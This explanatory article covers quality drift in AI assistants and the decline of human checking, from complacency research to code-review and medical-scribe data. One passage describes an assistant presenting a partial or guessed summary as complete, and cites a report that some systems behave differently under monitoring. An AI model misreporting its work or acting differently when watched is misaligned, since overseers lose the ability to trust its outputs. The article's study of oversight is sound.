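# Detecting gradual quality drift in AI assistants after users stop checking outputs

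## What quality drift is and why it is hard to see

Quality drift is a lasting, unannounced decline in the quality of an AI assistant's outputs. It can happen slowly or in small steps. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies. Most organisations rent access to a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, often through another company's product, and the provider can change what it supplies. Noticing a decline then depends largely on whether anyone still checks the outputs.

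An office might receive 1,000 contract summaries a week from an AI assistant. At first, the staff check every summary against its contract and find that about 2% contain an error that matters, such as a wrong notice period or a missing cap on liability. They correct these 20 summaries each week. The other 980 are fine, and after some months the staff stop opening the contracts and read only the summaries. If the error rate then rises to 4%, the office will act on all 40 incorrect summaries each week.

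People in the office would notice very little of this, because 96 summaries in 100 are still right. If twenty people share the work, each handles 50 summaries a week and now gets two bad ones instead of one. The bad summaries don't look bad on the page. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, describes the danger of drift as "slight wrongness, consistently, across a large volume of interactions".

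### The parts of a deployed assistant

The name on the product covers several things that can change separately.

One part that can change is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to a given text. Weights do not wear out, but a provider can replace them without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) tracked one such name, deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Software that called deepseek-chat throughout that period needed no changes, so its owners had no technical reason to check whether the model was still the same.

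The weights run on a serving system, meaning the provider's machines and the software that manages them. This software controls which model answers a request, how much computing the answer may use, which safety filters apply, and the numerical precision of the calculation. Quantization, or rounding the weights to fewer digits, makes a model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting companies and found that only one disclosed the precision it used for each model.

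The harness around the model consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the memory, the tools and the default settings. In the contract office, the harness includes the program that turns scanned pages into text. If an update causes that program to drop the annexes, the model summarises only the remaining text, and the summary looks as tidy as before.

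Quality can also drift because the user's inputs change. An assistant that does well on two-page supply agreements may do badly on leases with six schedules, and the provider doesn't control which of these the user gives it.

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change to a deployed system that materially affects users' experience but that the provider does not publicly disclose. Silent updates are an obvious source of quality drift, but they can also improve an assistant, and quality can fall without any update.

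### Four ways to get from 2% to 4%

Suppose the error rate climbs by a tenth of a percentage point each week. The office then gets one more bad summary each week than the week before, and after twenty weeks the error rate has reached 4%. Such a slow decline can happen when an assistant's memory fills with outdated notes about clients, when the library of standard clauses it consults becomes out of date, or when a provider moves customers' requests to a new model a few per cent at a time.

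Four updates in a year, each adding half a percentage point to the error rate, would have the same result. Each step adds five bad summaries a week, which is about as much as the weekly count varies by chance. With a steady error rate of 2%, the count averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a week with 25 errors is not unusual. Even an office that found every error would have trouble recognising a single step in the week it happened. These steps are drift rather than noise because they last. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes ways for companies to manage model updates, similarly distinguishes temporary performance fluctuations from silent updates, which can alter behaviour permanently and outside the deployer's control.

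Quality can also drift because the work changes while the assistant stays the same. Say the assistant makes an error in 1% of ordinary contracts and 11% of unusual ones. When one contract in ten is unusual, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If the office wins a new client and three contracts in ten are now unusual, the rate doubles to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%, even though the provider has changed nothing.

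Misbehaviour here means conduct that the user would object to if they saw it. An assistant might process the first thirty pages of a ninety-page contract and present the result as a summary of the whole. Or it might fail to open an annex and fill the gap with the clause that such annexes usually contain, without saying so. Many of these summaries would be correct, because the unread text is often standard. Unlike an ordinary error, such as one caused by a lost annex, misbehaviour may depend on whether anyone is looking. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, list deceptive behaviour among the things that are hard to detect after release, because some systems seem to operate differently under monitoring.

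### Why the causes look alike from outside

In all four cases the office sees the same product name and layout and no error message, but the cases call for quite different responses. If the office blames the provider when its own contracts have changed, it may switch to another assistant and find the same 4% there. An office that mistakes a bad update for a change in its contracts will put up with the update.

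The best recent evidence suggests that the cause of drift can't be worked out from the outputs alone. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave several models a venture capital task in which they read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. One of the models was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers choose precisely because it is not supposed to change. Facchini ran it 5,400 times in September 2025 and 5,400 times a year later, with byte-identical prompts.

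The pattern of bias had changed. The extra money for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium for French names, 0.30 a year earlier, had disappeared. Another run five weeks after the second showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary run-to-run variation a less likely explanation. But the evidence rests on the nine measured effects taken together, since no single one passed the strictest statistical test, and the 2025 run did not record which model version the provider reported serving. The evidence also concerns bias, not accuracy, so it shows that behavior changed under the same model name but does not show whether quality declined.

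Facchini could not tell which of two explanations was correct, even with 10,800 responses and every prompt held constant. In what the study calls version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for instance through new filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider puts a different model behind the same name. An office that keeps no fixed prompts, and whose contracts differ every week, is in a much weaker position to tell which has happened.

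The office cannot look up the answer either. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other software calls a model) discloses which dated version the chatbot runs on at a given time. They also found that providers document launches and prices far more consistently than changes in the behaviour of models already in service.

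Even without drift, the same model can also answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. So if a staff member runs a contract through the assistant again and gets a different summary, they have learned almost nothing about drift.

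### Checking, and things that resemble it

Four quantities recur in any account of this problem, and everyday words for them are too loose to calculate with.

The error rate (*e*) is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters. Somebody has to decide which errors matter. In a summary, a wrong termination date does, but a misspelt street name probably does not.

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the assistant. For a contract summary, it is what a competent person finds by reading the contract. The office bought an assistant to avoid the expense of that reading. If a careful reading takes half an hour, establishing ground truth for a week's 1,000 summaries takes 500 hours, or the full-time work of about a dozen people. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes the same difficulty across deployed AI systems, where correct labels often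 arrive late, are expensive or never become available.

The verification rate (*v*) is the share of outputs that someone checks against something other than the output itself. The staff in the contract office read all 1,000 summaries, some of them attentively, but their verification rate is zero because they do so without checking any against the contracts. Reading a summary can expose a contradiction or a garbled sentence, but it cannot reveal that the summary gives thirty days where clause 14 of the contract gives sixty. If the software asks each reader to click "approve", *v* will still be zero, even though the office will have a record of 1,000 approvals a week.

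The catch rate (*s*) is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. It is higher for careful checks than for hasty ones. If someone opens the contract and looks up only the clauses that the summary mentions, that counts as a check towards *v*. But it will almost never reveal a clause that the summary left out, so *s* is close to zero for omissions.

Both *v* and *s* describe what people do, not how much they say they trust the assistant. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) likewise treats overreliance, meaning reliance on a model beyond what it can do, as an action rather than a feeling, and argues that saving time can produce it as easily as trust can. Fluent writing lowers *s*. The paper notes that models state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes errors hard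 to detect.

Psychologists who study automation use "automation complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system too little because it has seemed reliable. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. "Automation bias" means trusting a system's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. It leads to errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag) and errors of commission (acting on wrong advice).

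Both kinds of error occur in the contract office. A manager makes an error of omission by signing a contract with an unlimited liability clause that went unnoticed because the summary did not mention it. A manager makes an error of commission by sending a termination notice on the date in the summary, although an email from the client gives a different date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes both as established in aviation and monitoring tasks, and cites newer evidence of automation bias in work with AI, including medical diagnosis.

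### Signals that exist only if someone checks

Organisations normally learn about a product's quality from complaints, ratings and corrections. For an AI assistant, nearly all of these come from people who compared an output with something else and found it inadequate. People tend to make fewer comparisons as a system proves reliable, so this feedback declines whether or not quality changes.

Reported errors can fall even as the assistant gets worse. Suppose that staff choose which summaries to check without knowing which are wrong, and report every error they find. The number of reported errors per week is then about 1,000 × *v* × *s* × *e*, where *v* is the share of summaries checked, *s* is the share of errors caught in those summaries, and *e* is the error rate. At first, staff check half the summaries and catch 80% of the errors in them. With an error rate of 2%, they report 1,000 ×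 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 8 errors a week. Later, they check one summary in ten, just as carefully, and the error rate has risen to 4%, so they report 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.04 = 3.2 errors a week. The true number of errors has doubled, but the number in the log has fallen by more than half. A manager who treats the log as a measure of quality will conclude that the assistant is improving, and may reduce checking further.

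It is also optimistic to assume that people report every error they find. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The number of corrections therefore depends partly on how easy the correction button is to use. Asking for ratings does not help much either. A participant in a workshop behind the report by Rao and colleagues expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Such surveys would probably miss the drift in the contract office, where nobody is unhappy yet.

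Ordinary automatic monitoring does not replace users' checks, because it is designed to detect crashes and slow responses. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. The software reports no fault, satisfaction scores begin to dip, and the problem has gone on for weeks by the time someone identifies the pattern. This error is relatively easy to notice, since a traveller can see on the screen that the flight has a stop. A bad summary of a contract is harder to notice, because users would have to open the contract to find the error, and they no longer do.

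Some errors come to light without a deliberate check, such as when a renewal date passes or the other party to a contract sues. But this evidence can arrive months or years after the summary, one case at a time, and only for errors harmful enough that somebody complains. Each case is also easy to explain away, because everyone knew the assistant had always got 2% of its summaries wrong. In the meantime the office has only its error log, and with *v* at zero the log stays empty whether the error rate is 2%, 4% or 40%.

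## Why people check less as a system proves reliable

Psychologists encountered this problem in aircraft cockpits long before AI assistants existed. As automation took over more of the flying, pilots became supervisors of machines that were usually right, and some monitored them too little. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote the definition of "complacency" that NASA used to classify aviation incidents: self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Researchers have argued ever since about when such an assumption is unjustified, because it may be reasonable to check a reliable system only rarely.

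### Missed faults in a flight simulator

The same laboratory produced the first measurements of the effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC flight simulator in two experiments. In the main one, people steered with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges, all at the same time. When a gauge's pointer moved off centre, software normally detected the fault and reset the pointer. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

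The 1992 report describes this experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for half of them and 9 for the rest. For the others it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

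The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people whose software had constant reliability stayed low. Reaction times did not differ, and the people who neglected the gauges did not steer or manage their fuel any better.

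The reliability of the constant software made no difference. People whose software missed seven of the 16 faults in each block did no better than people whose software missed two. The varying software caught 11.5 of 16 faults on average, which is between the two constant levels, so average reliability can't explain why its users were more alert. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who repeatedly meet a thing in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. An assistant that gets 98% of its summaries right every week gives its users little reason to revise their view of it. But the most reliable software in the experiment still missed one fault in eight, so applying the result to an assistant with a 2% error rate is an extrapolation.

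For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the gauge software off, leaving the person to find all 16 faults in each block. People who had worked with constant software improved but never caught up with the others.

In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and variations in the software's reliability did not affect it. People could evidently watch the gauges, and did so when they had nothing else to do.

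### How attention moves away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey base their explanation on this competition between tasks. In their model, a person's attitude to automation, the system's record, and the amount of other work waiting together determine how the person divides their attention. Neglecting steering or fuel causes visible problems for a pilot, while neglecting the automated task usually doesn't, so the pilot's attention moves towards the manual work.

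As a system proves reliable, people look less often at the raw information behind its results, or look at it without taking it in. Because the system is usually right, this saves time immediately and at first has no visible consequence. Each uneventful day makes the next check seem less necessary. Noticing an error lowers people's trust and makes them start checking again, but the less they check, the fewer errors they notice. When the system does fail, they either miss a problem it didn't flag (an error of omission) or act on its incorrect output (an error of commission).

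In the contract office, these reminders quickly become rare as an employee checks less. An employee who checks all 50 summaries each week and catches 80% of the errors will find a bad summary in most weeks, or 0.8 a week on average. If the employee checks only five, the average falls to 0.08 a week, or one bad summary about every three months. After months without finding an error, the employee will probably check even fewer.

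Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with a reliable system mostly gives people more evidence that checking is unnecessary, although training that exposes them to deliberate failures may do better. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. This suggests that the usual corporate remedy, a notice at the bottom of the screen reminding users that AI can make mistakes, may not help much.

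Their model organises the findings of many earlier experiments but does not quantify how far checking will fall. It also includes so many influences (personality, workload, the system's record) that it can be made to fit most results after the fact. Its central claim about competing tasks has the most direct support, because the effect disappeared in the 1993 experiment when participants had no other tasks.

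### When a check is worth its cost

Checking can also fall without any lapse of attention, simply because it stops being worth the money. A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

*e* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the error rate, *s* is the share of errors that a check catches, *L* is the loss from a missed error, and *c* is the cost of one check. Suppose a quick check at the contract office takes a few minutes, costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $100 on average. Checking then pays only when the error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 100) = 2.5%.

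At an error rate of 2%, checking all 1,000 summaries costs $2,000 a week and prevents 16 errors that would have cost $1,600, so the office saves $400 a week if it stops checking. At 4%, the same checks would prevent 32 errors that would have cost $3,200, so the office loses $1,200 a week if it doesn't check. A manager who sensibly stopped checking at 2% should therefore resume at 4%, but can learn of the rise only by checking.

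With these costs, the doubling changes the right decision only if a missed error costs between $62.50 and $125. Above $125, checking is worth the expense even at 2%, so the office should never have stopped. Below $62.50, it isn't worth the expense even at 4%. Real contracts will fall on both sides of that range. A missed liability clause might cost a thousand times as much as a slightly wrong notice period, so an office that uses one average loss for every contract will stop checking some that it should always check.

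The rule also undervalues checks because it counts only the errors they might catch. Checks also help the manager estimate the error rate, which matters for every later summary. If the manager kept checking 20 summaries a week at a 2% error rate, the checks would cost $40 and prevent $32 of losses on average. The net cost of $8 a week is small compared with the $1,200 a week that the office would lose if the error rate doubled unnoticed, although so few checks would take a long time to reveal the change. So even on the economic account, stopping completely is usually a mistake.

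### The case against calling it complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 that missed faults do not by themselves show complacency. Someone watching several things can look at only one at a time. If one of them rarely fails, the best plan is to check it rarely, and a person who follows that plan will still miss some faults that occur between checks. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that the person checked less often than that.

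This is a good objection, and most discussions of complacent users leave it out. Given the costs above, an employee is right to skip checking a summary when the error rate is 2%, even if they are unlucky and that summary turns out to be a bad one.

In their 2004 paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson defined the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned a penalty to departures from it, and applied this measure to earlier data. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the data did not fit complacency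 as an explanation for the poor monitoring.

The 1992 results are also hard to explain on Moray and Inagaki's account. People whose software missed seven faults in each block had three and a half times as much to gain from watching the gauges as people whose software missed two. If they had been weighing that benefit against the attention watching took from other tasks, they should have watched more closely and caught a larger share of the missed faults, but they didn't. The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the experimenters set no penalty for missing a fault, so the best amount of watching is undefined. The second experiment in the 1993 paper doesn't help decide between the accounts. When people have nothing else to do, they give up almost nothing by looking at a gauge, so both accounts predict that they will look.

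Better evidence would start with records of where people look, such as eye movements in a simulator or a log of how often office staff open the contract behind a summary. Researchers could then change the stakes while keeping the system the same. If the loss from a missed error rises from $100 to $200, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. Staff who had stopped checking at a 2% error rate because it cost more than it saved should then start again, while staff who had lost the habit might still not check.

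Researchers could also tell staff, truthfully, that the error rate has doubled. Staff who had been checking less because it didn't seem worth the effort would start again immediately and continue for as long as it was worthwhile. If they had been checking less because other work drew their attention away, checking would probably rise after the announcement and then fall again when they got busy with other work.

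A third kind of evidence would be errors that people miss with the contract open in front of them. Moray and Inagaki's argument is about how often to look, so it can explain why someone never opened the contract, but not why someone who opened it missed the error.

### Rare errors are harder to see

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Researchers now call this the low-prevalence effect. WBUR (2011) gives an example from one of Wolfe's talks, based on laboratory experiments with X-rays of luggage. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 bags containing weapons when they are in a stack of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000.

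Those figures happen to match the contract office, which has 20 bad summaries in 1,000. Missing four in 20 is a catch rate of 80%, the rate used in the calculations above, and missing nine in 20 is a catch rate of 55%. If the staff's catch rate fell in the same way, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile would rise from 2.5% to 3.6%. Checking would then seem even less worthwhile to them, partly because they had become worse at it.

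The effect also occurs among experts doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave experienced mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. HealthManagement's article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% when a large share of the images contained cancer. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. According to the same article, people have little voluntary control over the effect, so a reader can't overcome it just by remembering that the search is important.

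Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching images report fewer real targets and fewer false alarms when targets are rare. This suggests that they demand more evidence before they say a target is there. They also give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. A reviewer in the contract office might similarly stop reading after the first few clauses agree with the summary, or see an odd phrase about renewal and assume that it means what the summary says.

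The effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. In some laboratory experiments, observers who could correct their last response caught their own mistakes, so part of the effect may come from answering too fast. That explanation is less convincing for the mammogram readers, who were doing their ordinary clinical work. However, all of these studies used images, and comparing a summary with a contract is a different task. A reader with a list of clauses to look up may be less affected than someone scanning a picture for anything suspicious.

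If the effect carries over, the catch rate falls along with the verification rate, which would make the office's error log even more misleading. With one summary in ten checked and a 4% error rate, a catch rate of 55% would cut the number of errors reported each week from 3.2 to 2.2. The rise in the error rate would do little to make checkers more attentive, because errors are still rare at 4%.

### When nobody has to answer for the check

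The economic rule so far assumes that the same person does the checks and bears the losses. In practice, an employee spends a few minutes checking, and the firm or its client bears most of the loss. If the employee expects to bear only a tenth of a $100 loss, checking is worthwhile for them only when the error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 10) = 25%. An office would soon stop using an assistant with that error rate, so an employee in this position would never check unless someone else required it.

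Experiments on responsibility for checking support the same conclusion, though less strongly than their summary suggests. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who acted as employees using AI to prepare work for customers. In the first, participants reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate. One wrongly described the shop as open around the clock, and another advertised free shipping on all orders, although the instructions listed limited opening hours and a $50 minimum for free shipping. Le and Kunz told some participants to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

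Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each additional point was associated with 1.75 times the odds of accepting the false opening hours and 1.6 times the odds of accepting the false shipping offer. Complacency scores were unrelated to whether people accepted the accurate posts, so complacent participants were missing errors, not just approving of AI in general.

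The second experiment repeated the test with 160 people who worked in retail, using an AI-written report containing invented customer praise for a product's colours. Le and Kunz found the same pattern, and years of experience in the industry had no significant effect on complacency. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts, although experience in retail is not the same as experience in checking AI. In the third experiment, which used an email for a car dealership, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not believe more strongly in the AI's expertise.

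The remaining experiments were about working conditions. In one, participants handled a refund request, and the AI's report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Participants who felt less accountable were significantly more complacent, but only when the procedure was complicated and they also had several other urgent tasks. This fits the simulator experiments, where faults went unnoticed only when people had other things to do.

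Whether people see the work as a team effort also matters. Le and Kunz asked participants to schedule appointments for a clinic and gave them an AI-generated timetable that ignored a doctor's request for a break. The more complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output when the job was described as part of a closely connected team effort, but not when it was described as independent work. Each member of a team can assume that a colleague will check, so all twenty people in an office that shares the summaries could leave the checking to someone else.

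In the last experiment, participants decided whether to use an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed a customer's power supply for a fault in a television. Le and Kunz told some of them that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge them on the result. More complacent participants were more likely to accept wrong output, but only if they were judged on procedure. An office that requires staff to click "approve" on every summary is also judging them on procedure.

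These effects are modest, and Le and Kunz's causal claims are slightly stronger than their analysis supports. The regressions use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt, which the instructions influenced but did not fully determine. In the first experiment, the two groups' average ratings were 6.07 and 5.63 on a seven-point scale, so even the people with light instructions felt quite accountable. A one-point drop in felt accountability, acting through complacency, raised the odds of accepting the post with false opening hours by only about 17%.

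The experiments also didn't measure how checking changes over time. Each participant saw one to four AI outputs in an invented job, without months of good outputs beforehand or a real customer to lose. The results show that unclear responsibility can reduce checking even before a system has proved reliable, but they can't show how much less people check once it has. That requires records of people using real assistants over a long period.

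## How often people check AI assistants, and how that changes

Most of the evidence about checking comes from software development, where the tools record every approval. But approvals are a poor measure of checking, because a very high approval rate is compatible with both careful checking and none. If the staff of the contract office reject a summary only when a check finds an error, the share they approve is 1 − *v* × *s* × *e*, where *v* is the verification rate, *s* the catch rate and *e* the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, staff who check every summary and catch 80% of the errors approve 98.4% of summaries, while staff who check nothing approve 100%.

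Records of people's behaviour over months are the best evidence of how it changes, but the available records contain counts of approvals, interruptions or edits, not checks. Comparisons made at a single moment are weaker evidence because they can't show a trend, although in some of them researchers measured checking by planting errors. People's own accounts are the weakest evidence of how often they check, but they help explain why people stop checking.

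### Seven months of code reviews

The most detailed record concerns people who review code written by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. A coding agent submits a change to a program as a "pull request", and a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes, or just comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied such reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They analysed 11,429 reviews written over seven months in 2025 by the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

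Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approvals rose less between the early and late halves of each reviewer's experience, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This comparison is probably the better guide to a typical reviewer, because the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so a tenth of that person's experience is one or two pull requests. Of all reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

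Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code) fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The total length of the comments in a review fell from 18.6 words to 13.5.

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This delay includes the time a pull request waits before anyone looks at it, so a longer queue would increase it even if people weren't reading more carefully. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the more likely cause, but they can't rule out a change in the times at which agents submitted their work.

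To test whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had dropped to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten percentage points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, the comparison uses monthly averages, because too few reviewers had enough reviews in both periods to track changes in individuals.

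### Habit or sound updating

Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more approvals. They may have been overloaded, leaving pull requests for longer and then approving them to clear the backlog. Or they may have grown used to acceptable code and stopped inspecting it closely, which the paper calls "reflexive habituation".

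They favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because the same reviewers approved more and commented less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely moved did not comment less. They argue that reviewers who had merely formed a better opinion of the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before.

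The number of comments is an imperfect measure of how carefully a reviewer checks code, because even someone who reads every line has less to comment on when the code is better. Approvals also come with fewer comments partly because people usually write more when they send work back than when they accept it. And reviewers who have good reason to trust the code more may reasonably check it less, since checks catch fewer problems when errors are rarer.

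The largest gap is that nobody measured the quality of the agents' code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that all four agents in their main analysis received updates during 2025. If the code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Shorter pull requests don't explain the pattern, since the typical length did not fall, but pull requests of the same length can differ greatly in quality.

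Two further analyses help only a little. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's record to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%, which counts against the idea that the code improved for everybody at once. But each person's experience increases with the date, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects. Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent, and found similar rises of about nine or ten points for three of the agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex). That could mean that the reviewers had changed or that all three agents had improved.

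The rise in approvals is well established, but its cause is unclear. If inspection did fall, the cause matters less, because a reviewer who had good reasons to stop checking will miss a later decline just as easily as one who stopped out of habit. In either case, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while it runs. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

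Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

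Interruptions are an imperfect measure of how often users check an agent's work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. Users can interrupt for the reasons in the last two groups without having examined the work.

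Anthropic also points out that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards step-by-step approval. Part of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing a setting they never liked. Dropout may also affect the comparison, since people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those the tool has served well.

The pattern may not carry over to other work. Programmers can check code by running it, but Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take another form, where verifying an output requires as much expertise as producing it. In the contract office, staff can't interrupt the assistant partway through a summary, because each one arrives finished.

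Users who keep the approval prompts seldom refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't demonstrate fatigue, since most of the commands are presumably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on some requests, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

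Many users also let the assistant run commands without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. In those sessions, nobody reviews commands before they run, though the user may still examine the finished code.

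### Doctors and AI-written notes

The best data outside software come from medicine. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 physicians at a US health network as they gained access to an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. The share of drafts physicians kept was about 5 percentage points higher in months two to five than in their first month, and about 12 points higher in months six to twelve. Physicians accepted roughly 80% to 90% of the AI's text without changing it, and that share also rose with experience.

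Aslim and colleagues see this as learning. Experienced physicians recorded more audio per note and rated the notes slightly higher, which would make sense if they had learned to conduct appointments in ways that give the scribe better material. For example, a doctor who describes an examination aloud may get a more complete draft.

The data can't distinguish that from declining attention, because they measure acceptance. A doctor who signs a correct draft leaves the same record whether they read it closely or not at all. The scribe lets physicians highlight any passage of the note to see the part of the transcript it came from. A log of how often they do this would be much closer to a verification rate. The health network keeps the recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so notes can't be checked against them after that.

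Doctors have an advantage over the contract office's staff because they were at the appointment and can compare a note with what they remember.

Clinicians also differ widely in how much they change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes from a similar scribe. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words to 69.3%. An office-wide average could therefore hide several people who change almost nothing.

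Drafts of messages to patients fared worse. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in a Dutch-speaking setting. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used such drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

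These figures suggest that professionals don't simply accept whatever an assistant gives them. But each figure covers a single period, and an edit does not necessarily mean that someone checked the output. In one example from the Dutch-language study, the clinician added sympathy for the patient's stomach flu and changed the advice on when to send a sample. Only the second edit concerns the medical content, but counting changed words does not distinguish between them.

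### Planted errors and what people caught

Researchers can test whether people are checking by showing them an error and recording how they respond. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

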